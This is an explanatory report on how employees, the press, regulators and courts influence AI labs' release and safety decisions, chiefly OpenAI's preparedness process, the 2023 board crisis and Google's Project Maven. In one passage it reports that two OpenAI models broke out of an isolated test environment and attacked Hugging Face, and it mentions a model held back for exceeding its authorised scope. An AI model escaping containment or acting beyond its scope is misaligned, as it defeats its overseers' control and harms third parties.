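# How workers, the public, the press and governments influence AI companies' release and safety decisions

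## Who decides on a release, and three ways to influence the decision

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each lab decides for itself when to release a model (make it available to customers or the public), whether to hold it back, and which safeguards to add first. In the United States, a lab can launch a model without the kind of regulatory approval that a drug maker needs before selling a new medicine.

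Since 2018, employees, users, campaigners, journalists, regulators and governments have all tried to change AI companies' release and safety decisions. They have asked companies to drop contracts, delay launches and publish test results, and companies have sometimes then done so. Whether the requests caused those decisions is harder to establish. It depends on who makes the decision, how others can influence that person, and what evidence would show that the outcome wasn't a coincidence.

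### Inside the company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas in which a model could contribute to mass harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. "Critical" means a new kind of danger, such as enabling an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing such a model.

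Staff test a model against these thresholds and write reports on its capabilities and the planned safeguards. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. It cannot block a launch, and OpenAI states that it has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice or decide without its participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

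OpenAI's board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it named Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as chair and promised to brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the policy, but they have no vote. Anyone who wants a launch delayed therefore has to influence the chief executive, or directors willing to overrule the chief executive.

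The leadership also controls the policy, since the advisory group only recommends changes to it. The policy allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Management also controls the safety staff's positions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

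During 2026 OpenAI moved some checks to earlier stages. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before employees could use it outside research, and another before it went to customers. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" review these judgements but does not promise that it will. OpenAI drew on Anthropic's and Meta's written safety policies, but other companies may divide authority differently.

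### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's account of how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and how it decides which incidents it must report to the authorities. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But the company itself judges whether a model is within those levels and writes the justification, with recommendations from the advisory group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts. On this account, the law shapes OpenAI's procedures and disclosures, but the company decides whether a particular model's risk is acceptable.

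A state can also sue afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of an isolated environment during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which are general law and long predate such models. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Bonta's complaint is about testing, and one of the two models was unreleased at the time, so a rule that covered only launches would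 have missed much of what he objects to.

### Agenda-setting, preference-shaping and bargaining

Agenda-setting means making decision-makers deal with an issue or option they would otherwise have left aside. The term comes from research on the media. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and compared their answers with the news they were getting. The issues that voters ranked as most important closely matched those the media covered most, though this doesn't show who influenced whom, because editors also follow their readers. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had described the opposite process, in which some people hold power because they can keep a question from coming up at all. In a lab, for example, the option of a two-month delay may be missing from the papers for the launch meeting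 even though nobody has rejected it.

Preference-shaping means changing what decision-makers, staff or users want or believe, so that they choose differently without being threatened. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), called this the third dimension of power, after winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda. Lukes was describing domination, in which the powerful shape the wishes of the weak so thoroughly that no grievance arises. Here the term also covers honest persuasion. Employees can convince an executive that a test result is alarming, or an executive can convince employees that a fast launch is the responsible course.

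Bargaining means getting a concession from a company by being able to withhold something it needs, such as labour, customers' business or legal permission. A concession is any change in the company's decision or policy towards what the people pressing it asked for.

An invented example helps distinguish these. A lab plans to launch a model on 1 June. Three hundred of its 1,500 employees sign a petition for a two-month delay so that colleagues can finish testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks. The chief executive agrees to the delay.

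A petition to delay a release can influence the decision in three ways. The first is agenda-setting. The chief executive might never have considered a delay, because the launch team had only asked which customers should go first. If a newspaper prints the petition and two directors ask about it, the delay goes on the agenda for the next meeting, though the meeting could still reject it. The second is preference-shaping. The petition might include test results that middle managers had left out of their summaries, and these might convince the chief executive that the model is more dangerous than it had seemed. An anonymous memo with the same results would have the same effect. The third is bargaining. If 40 of the signatories run the company's computing clusters and have announced that they will resign on 1 June, the chief executive might order the extra tests even while thinking them pointless.

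A real petition would probably work in more than one of these ways, and an outsider sees only the petition and the delay. It helps to ask whether the company would still have delayed if the signatories had been unable to hurt it. The answer matters because an executive whose beliefs have changed may keep testing more thoroughly for years, while one who gave in to a threat has reason to return to the old practice once the threat is gone.

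### When a threat works

Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving it (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Managers take a complaint more seriously when they know that the person complaining could leave. Yet where leaving is easy, those who care most about the problem may be the first to go, which reduces complaints from inside. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied both ideas to AI workers and borrowed a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

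In symbols, a company concedes when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the other side will carry out its threat, *L* is the company's loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of conceding. The company estimates all three. In the invented case, suppose the delay would cost the company $50 million and the resignation of the 40 engineers would cost it $200 million. The chief executive should then agree to the delay if the estimated probability that the engineers will resign is above one quarter.

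That probability, *p*, depends on how much the engineers would lose by resigning, *k* (salary, forfeited shares, perhaps a work visa), and the most they are able and willing to lose, *m*. If *k* is larger than *m*, nobody has reason to believe them, *p* falls towards zero, and even an enormous *L* does not help. An engineer with a rival's offer has a good outside option (what a party gets if there is no agreement), and so a small *k*. In a group, each engineer may be ready to leave only if the others do, so public signatures can raise *p* suddenly once enough people have signed.

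The simple condition holds only if a delay ensures that the engineers stay. If they would still leave with probability *q* after a delay, the company gains only (*p* − *q*) × *L* by delaying, and an executive who believes they have already decided to go has little reason to meet their demand. *C* also includes more than lost revenue, since a company that yields once may expect another petition.

Some concessions, however, require companies to give up almost nothing. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* how 2,843 technology workers pledged, after the 2016 US election, to resist building databases that target people by religion or national origin. Facebook, Apple, Google and others then made commitments against a Muslim registry. The government never pursued that policy, so the companies gave up little business, and even slight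 pressure could have been enough to win the commitments.

### What American labour law leaves to management

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that the employer has recognised or must by law recognise. Hardly any staff at AI labs have such a union, but US federal law still protects some joint action. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers employees who act together over pay, hours and other working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and an employer may not dismiss them for it. The Act excludes supervisors, roughly those who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other people. That probably includes many of the team leaders whose departure would hurt a lab most. A petition about a model's danger to the public is at best a borderline case under Section 7, because it concerns the product rather than working conditions.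 A petition against night shifts before a rushed launch is more likely to be protected.

A recognised union would require the employer to bargain, but only over some subjects. The main authority on the limits of that duty is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A New York cleaning company employed about 35 people at a Brooklyn nursing home, and in March 1977 they voted for a union. The company was losing money on the contract and ended it that summer, giving the workers three days' notice and refusing to negotiate. The Court held, with two justices dissenting, that the company had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself.

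Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, sorted management decisions by how closely they touch employment. Work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment. Advertising, financing and "product type and design" have "only an indirect and attenuated impact on the employment relationship". Closing part of a business falls between the two groups, because it destroys jobs but management makes the decision on grounds of profit. The Court weighed how much bargaining over such decisions would benefit labour relations against the burden it would place on the business. It found the burden greater, partly because management may need "speed, flexibility, and secrecy".

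Releasing a model looks very much like a decision about product type and design. Under the Court's reasoning, a union at an AI lab probably could not force the company to negotiate over whether or when to launch, though the Court left other management decisions, such as automation, to be judged on their own facts. The union could still demand talks about a launch's effects on its members, such as overtime or layoffs. It might also argue that a right to refuse certain projects is a work rule, which seems plausible but would need a ruling.

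A company could choose to go further and agree with a union to an outside safety review before each release, and the clause would be enforceable. The union may propose such a clause but may not insist on it to the point of deadlock. Even where the duty to bargain applies, the employer must only meet, supply information and consider proposals in good faith. It need not agree, though it then risks a strike.

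In the terms used above, American law lowers *k* for staff who press over their working conditions and does little for staff who press over the product. Their leverage on a release has to come mainly from how hard they are to replace. (Britain has its own procedure for union recognition.)

### Five tests of whether pressure caused a decision

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but it proves the least. The change has to come after the pressure, and it should come soon after if the claim is that a threat worked. Boag and colleagues give a timeline for facial recognition. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use in June 2020, amid mass protests over the murder of George Floyd and a day after IBM had left the business. Two years is too long for the letter to have worked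 as a threat by itself. Boag and colleagues credit the earlier research and campaigning with giving companies a worked-out option to adopt when the protests came. The long gap is much weaker evidence against this claim about agenda-setting.

A company's earlier plans can weaken or strengthen a claim that outside pressure changed its decision. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The older text partly supports this. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level, so some revision was due. But OpenAI itself attributes its restructured containment systems to the breach. The evidence that pressure worked would be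 far stronger if a company had planned to do the opposite, for example if it abandoned a fixed launch date within days of a threat.

Internal documents and stated reasons come next. An email written for colleagues, or testimony under oath, deserves more trust than a press statement, since a company may hide the effect of pressure to avoid inviting more, or exaggerate its responsiveness to win goodwill. When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The reason is more credible for being specific, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would have set the bar as high under less outside pressure.

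Reporters can also read too much into a company's words. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presented OpenAI's decision as an admission that political pressure had forced it to let in outside evaluators. OpenAI had written only that the work "also" supports its commitments under a White House accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed outside evaluation before the companies signed the accord.

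Researchers also need to look for rival explanations. A lab may delay a model because it is short of computing power, because the product is unfinished, or because its own accident has alarmed its managers. The Hugging Face breach could have changed OpenAI's practice even if no journalist or official had taken an interest. Similarly, Boag and colleagues place the government's failure to pursue the Muslim registry directly after the technology workers' refusal, but governments also drop campaign promises for legal and political reasons.

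The remaining test is to compare the company with others that nobody pressured. If they made the same change at the same time, pressure on one company explains little. However, there are few AI labs and they watch one another, so their decisions may not be independent. Amazon, for example, made its announcement a day after IBM's. The comparison works best when only one company was pressured, as with a revolt by its own staff or an order from a regulator. The choice of cases can also mislead. Boag and colleagues drew on an archive built largely from news searches and chose three successful campaigns to describe. Petitions that failed quietly are less likely to reach the news, so a success rate calculated from such material would be too high.

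There is strong evidence that pressure influenced a decision when the company had firm plans to do otherwise, reversed them soon after the pressure began, and privately gave the pressure as its reason, while rivals that weren't pressured carried on as before. Few decisions have all of this evidence. If only the timing fits, we can say only that pressure may have contributed. It may also have changed the date of a decision the company would have made anyway.

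## OpenAI, November 2023: staff threaten to leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, after almost all the staff had threatened to resign, it agreed to take him back. No other AI lab has publicly faced a staff threat of this size. The board had firm plans to carry on without Altman and dropped them soon after the threat, which is strong evidence that the pressure mattered. The staff wanted Altman back but did not ask OpenAI to change how it tested or released its models.

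### From Friday to Wednesday

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a structure that could raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board stayed in control. By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors. The independent directors, who held no shares in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

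On Friday 17 November the other four board members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* that the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers also left, including the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI.

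Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to run the company without Altman. They considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified about the idea in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest up to $13 billion in OpenAI, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them.

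The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, according to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal. But a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that the board was prepared to test whether people would quit.

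On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly offered the signatories jobs at their existing pay (The Hill, *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*). Late that night the two sides reached a deal, which OpenAI announced on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined him. The changes took formal effect on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. The three researchers had come back, and Altman told the staff that "we didn't lose a single employee".

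The staff won most of what they had asked for. However, D'Angelo kept his seat although they had wanted every director to leave, Hurd did not join, and neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at that point. Taylor, whom the signatories had proposed, became chair. In that respect, the letter also helped set the agenda by giving the negotiators a name to consider.

It's harder to say how much the staff achieved by themselves. OpenAI's investors were exploring legal action against the board, and Microsoft was openly backing Altman. The directors had also lost their own alternative, a merger with Anthropic. The letter's threat to leave would have been much less believable without Microsoft's job offer, so there is little point in trying to separate their effects.

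None of the staff's known demands concerned safety, and the staff won no safety measures. Altman promised further investment in safety and Taylor promised better governance and an independent review, but neither announced a new test or a new condition for releasing a model. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Team, later testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team and its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Nothing suggests that the letter led OpenAI to disband the teams, but the signatories had not asked for anything that would have prevented it.

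But employees could sign the letter out of concern for safety. Campbell, who signed it, told the jury that she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety.

### Did the board act for safety reasons?

Judging by the board's public statement and Sutskever's memo and testimony, Altman's removal looks like a dispute about management. The statement mentioned Altman's honesty and OpenAI's mission, but no model or safety test. The longest known internal case against him is the 52-page memo, which Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of lying persistently, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

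But some of the alleged lies were about safety checks. One section of the memo accuses Altman of misleading Murati about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the company's deployment safety board. Musk's lawyers argued at trial in 2026 that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a similar episode from late 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's concerns.

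The evidence does not fully support the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever heard it from Murati and did not check it with the company lawyer involved. He admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He also called the process that led to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed this on the directors' inexperience.

OpenAI says Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the board broke down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It gave this explanation in March 2024 in a summary of findings from WilmerHale, the law firm Taylor and Summers chose to review the events. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

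The two accounts overlap. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. A director could have those doubts without thinking any particular model was dangerous. The evidence suggests that at least some directors thought they couldn't oversee safety while Altman was in charge, but it does not support the claim that the board dismissed him to stop a dangerous launch.

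Most of the staff knew little of this when they signed. The board gave them a one-line reason and no examples. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her own team she had influenced the decision. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

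### Putting numbers on the threat

For OpenAI's board, the condition *p* × *L* > *C* was met if the expected loss from a mass resignation (*p* × *L*) exceeded the cost of taking Altman back (*C*). Reporters established how many people signed, the value investors were about to put on the company, and Microsoft's offer. Nobody has published the board's own estimates of *p*, *L* or *C*, so any values used here are assumptions.

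Employees could sign and still stay, so *p*, the chance of a mass departure, could differ from the 97% who signed. At the time, investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose the directors put *p* at 50%, and a mass departure would have destroyed $60 billion of that value. The expected loss from refusing would have been $30 billion. If conceding cost the equivalent of $10 billion, the board should have conceded at any *p* above one in six, including the 50% assumed here.

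Several facts made a high *p* reasonable. Brockman and three researchers had already left. The cost of leaving, *k*, was low because Microsoft had offered to match everyone's pay, and Salesforce's chief executive had offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. The loss was also avoidable, since the staff would stay if they got what they wanted.

This calculation is weakest for the independent directors, who owned no shares and had a duty to the non-profit's mission. Sutskever recalled that executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with the mission, and that Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with it. For a director who believed that, *L* might have been close to zero, and no number of signatures would have been enough.

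Microsoft's offer also weakened that position. If the board held out, Altman would stay in the field and lead most of the same people at Microsoft, where OpenAI's non-profit board had no authority. Refusing would then have gained the directors little, even by their own standards, so *C* was lower than it seemed on Friday.

### How company shares cut both ways

Employees at AI labs receive part of their pay in company shares. OpenAI was privately owned, so its staff could not sell theirs on a stock exchange and depended on occasional sales to investors. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the next sale, due to close within weeks, was in doubt. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to an extract in The Loadstar. After Altman's return the sale was back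 on, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, but it was delayed until the following year.

Investors had committed up to $1 billion, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*. Divided among 770 employees, that is at most $1.3 million each on average, and less in practice because other shareholders could sell too.

Suppose an employee hopes to sell shares for $1 million, and the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Her expected proceeds are $200,000 if she stays under Shear and $900,000 if the threat to resign brings Altman back. Her shares therefore give her a reason to sign, since a mass resignation would cost her at most the $200,000 she could expect under Shear.

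The same shares would give her a reason not to sign if Altman were still in charge, the sale were on course, and her colleagues wanted to threaten a mass resignation over a safety problem. If they carried out the threat, the chance of a sale would drop from 90% to 20%, and she would lose an expected $700,000. If the company gave in, she would gain no money, and a delayed product might lower the price of her shares.

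Resigning alone costs an employee less than this, because people who leave can keep shares they have already earned. Some former employees were waiting to sell theirs in 2023, and Sutskever testified that his interest in OpenAI had grown in value since he left in 2024. But employees who leave give up shares they have not yet earned, and OpenAI's exit agreements, which a later section covers, put even earned shares at risk.

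Companies can also use pay to keep people from leaving. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts a New York Times report that the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tried to break away in 2017. Google raised salaries and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

### If the staff had asked for a six-month delay

The table compares the real case with an invented one in which OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the company delayed a new model by six months.

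| | Altman's return | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who sign | 747 of 770, or 97% (reported) | 154 of 770, or 20% (assumed) |
| Matching job offer | From Microsoft, for all (reported) | None for the whole group (assumed) |
| *p*, chance that they leave | 50% (assumed) | 15% (assumed) |
| *L*, loss if they leave | $60 billion (assumed) | $8.6 billion (assumed) |
| *p* × *L* | $30 billion | $1.3 billion |
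| *C*, cost of conceding | $10 billion (assumed) | $3 billion (assumed) |
| Company's best choice | Concede | Refuse |

Fewer people would sign, both for the reasons just given about shares and because staff disagree about how dangerous a model is. Microsoft would have no obvious reason to help them, since a delay would hold up its own products. On the day of the dismissal, it said that its agreement with OpenAI gave it everything it needed for those products (Microsoft, 2023). Individual researchers could still find good jobs elsewhere, but a rival might release a similar model anyway, which would defeat the purpose of leaving.

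The loss would be smaller too. OpenAI could replace some of the 154 and would need few of them to launch a finished model. Their departure would mainly hurt later models. Under these assumptions, the company should refuse unless it puts the chance of their leaving above 35%.

Which employees sign can matter more than how many do. If the 154 included nearly everyone able to train the next model, *L* might be $40 billion. Even a 15% chance of losing them would then mean an expected loss of $6 billion, twice the cost of the delay.

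A delay is also harder to enforce than Altman's return, which the staff could see at once. Management could agree to six months and cut it to three after the job offers had expired, or offer two months at the start and divide the signatories. The staff would also be petitioning against the chief executive, who was on their side in 2023, so they couldn't expect his help. In a text message from that week, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter.

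### Belfield's five factors, in 2023 and 2026

Haydn Belfield, whose 2020 paper is the source of the definition of bargaining power used above, gives two explanations of how AI researchers exert influence. One is that they persuade as a community of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want similar policies, as the strategists behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence did. Such groups are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers early, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield expected AI researchers to keep their access to decision-makers but lose some influence as the terms of debate became fixed.

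This explains little of what happened at OpenAI. The staff were united and had access, but they did not use technical knowledge to change the directors' minds about AI. Sutskever, a director who changed sides, may be a partial exception, though people familiar with the matter said staff had been pressing him to do so all weekend.

Belfield's other explanation is that researchers are workers who bargain. He used five factors from the labour scholars Kenneth Dau-Schmidt and Benjamin Ellis, and thought in 2020 that all of them except the structure of bargaining favoured AI workers.

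Workers have more leverage when their employer's service needs constant upkeep, because the employer cannot sit out a dispute. They also have more when the employer depends on public goodwill. Both were true of OpenAI in 2023. By Monday some of its customers were approaching two rivals, Anthropic and Cohere, as a precaution. In 2026 customers can switch between several labs' models, which makes an interruption more costly. But a trained model can run for some time without the researchers who built it, so the need for upkeep helps the engineers who maintain the service more than it helps the researchers.

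Belfield thought employers had a structural advantage in bargaining, because technology workers had no unions and had often signed non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's staff had no union in 2023 either, but the support of their own executives made up for it. They would be in a much weaker position if they opposed those executives. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise, which Lovely says was the first such vote at a leading AI company.

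A company's production technology determines whether it can operate with very few staff. OpenAI would have had 23 people left if everyone who signed the letter had quit. Production technology is the factor that could change the most, because the labs are trying to automate their own research.

People with scarce skills are harder to replace. Belfield cited estimates of the world's AI talent that ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for specialists with little experience. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, relayed one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and put packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. By May 2026 Lovely was writing of billion-dollar packages. These figures cover different groups, so they cannot be read as a single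 trend, and they are a poor guide to the typical employee's pay. High pay can be a sign of leverage because it shows that a company badly wants to keep someone, but it also means that person loses more by resigning unless a rival will match it.

The last factor is commitment to joint action. Belfield mentions a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff joined the threat to leave, but they did so for their chief executive and, in many cases, their shares. Early in 2026, just over 100 OpenAI employees and nearly 1,000 from Google signed a joint letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Both companies later agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for "any lawful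 use". Later sections cover these deals and the staff letter of July 2026. Commitment evidently depends on the demand, and the 2023 figure is a poor guide to how many would sign for a safety measure.

### When AI does more of the research

Lovely argues that AI researchers should use their leverage soon because they are building technology that would eliminate it. Companies still need researchers to train better models, but the labs want AI systems that can do all of AI research and development. A company with such systems could replace its most expensive workers, and a threat to resign would then give them almost no leverage. Lovely expects this to happen later than 2026, the date some people in the industry have suggested. He doubts that staff can turn their employers away from that goal, even now, though he thinks they can influence decisions such as military contracts.

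Staff could lose leverage well before full automation. The worked example assumes that a mass departure would have cost OpenAI $60 billion and that the board put its probability at 50%. If AI systems could have offset 60% of the loss, *L* would have been $24 billion and the expected loss $12 billion, still slightly more than the assumed $10 billion cost of conceding. If they could have offset 80%, the expected loss would have been $6 billion, and the board should have refused. Automation would also weaken the staff's outside options, because rival labs would need fewer people too. That would raise *k* and make the threat harder to believe.

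The Brookings article predicts the opposite, that the power of AI talent will grow along with the technology because the skills are so scarce. It does not consider what happens if AI acquires those skills, but its argument can be extended to that case. Suppose a lab replaces 100 researchers with 20 who each direct a large number of AI systems. If the work cannot go on without human direction, one resignation now stops 5% of the research instead of 1%. Twenty people can also agree on a demand more easily than a hundred.

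This reply holds only if the judgement needed to direct research stays harder to automate than the research itself, and if the lab has nobody else to direct it. The second condition seems doubtful, since 80 experienced former colleagues would be looking for work. It could still hold if the job required recent knowledge of the lab's own systems, which people lose quickly after they leave.

Even if the reply is right, a small senior group would hold the remaining leverage. These people would probably hold the most shares, and a company could afford to pay 20 people far more each than it could pay 100. A private objection from one of them might stop a launch, while a letter from the rest of the staff would count for less than it did in 2023. Pay may eventually show which view is closer to the truth. If Lovely is right, even top researchers' pay should fall as automation spreads, whereas the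 reply implies that pay will rise further for the few who direct the work. The pay packages of 2026 fit the reply, but they would also fit Lovely's view if automation has not yet gone far enough to affect pay.

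## Google's military AI work, from the 2018 petition to the 2026 union application

Google employees have twice petitioned the company to stay out of military AI. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2026 it signed a wider agreement with the Pentagon despite a similar petition, and unions applied for recognition on behalf of staff at Google DeepMind. Google's staff were asking their executives to turn down business that the executives wanted, whereas OpenAI's staff had their dismissed chief executive on their side in 2023.

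### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied machine-learning software that flagged objects in the footage, such as vehicles, for a person to check. The company called this a non-offensive use. Employees who objected feared that the same software would help the military choose targets for drone strikes.

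Google did not announce the contract. Employees argued about it on internal forums, and Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. In April The New York Times published a letter that more than 3,000 employees had signed, asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that Google and its contractors would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned over the project, according to Gizmodo. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

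A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The staff won less than they had asked for, because Google let the existing contract run to its end and the new policy allowed other military work.

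### Staff pressure or press coverage?

The evidence that pressure caused this decision is strong, because Google had planned to do the opposite. In emails that The Intercept obtained, Google's sales staff expected about $15 million in the first 18 months and a programme budget that would grow to $250 million a year. Google gave this up two months after the letter became public, while Amazon and Microsoft kept seeking military contracts. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

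"Backlash" could mean criticism from staff, the press or both. Emails from September 2017, which The New York Times reported on 30 May 2018, show that managers worried about the press while discussing how to announce the contract, before most employees had heard of it. Fei-Fei Li, then Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI, and warned that the subject of AI weapons was "red meat to the media".

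Google took the work despite that worry. It gave up Maven only after employees had objected and the press had their letter to report. The leaked emails came out within two days of Greene's announcement and may have hastened it, but Google was already drafting its principles. Most likely both the employees and the press were needed, because coverage made the petition harder to ignore and reporters would have had much less to cover without the employees.

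None of these emails shows an executive deciding that Maven was wrong. Google seems to have yielded to pressure, which gave it a reason to return to military work once the pressure had eased. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who similarly said that staff leverage was never "very direct" and worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

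### How the concession ended

The 2018 petition changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued with Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the US Army gave it a $480 million contract for a system that grew out of the project. The military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

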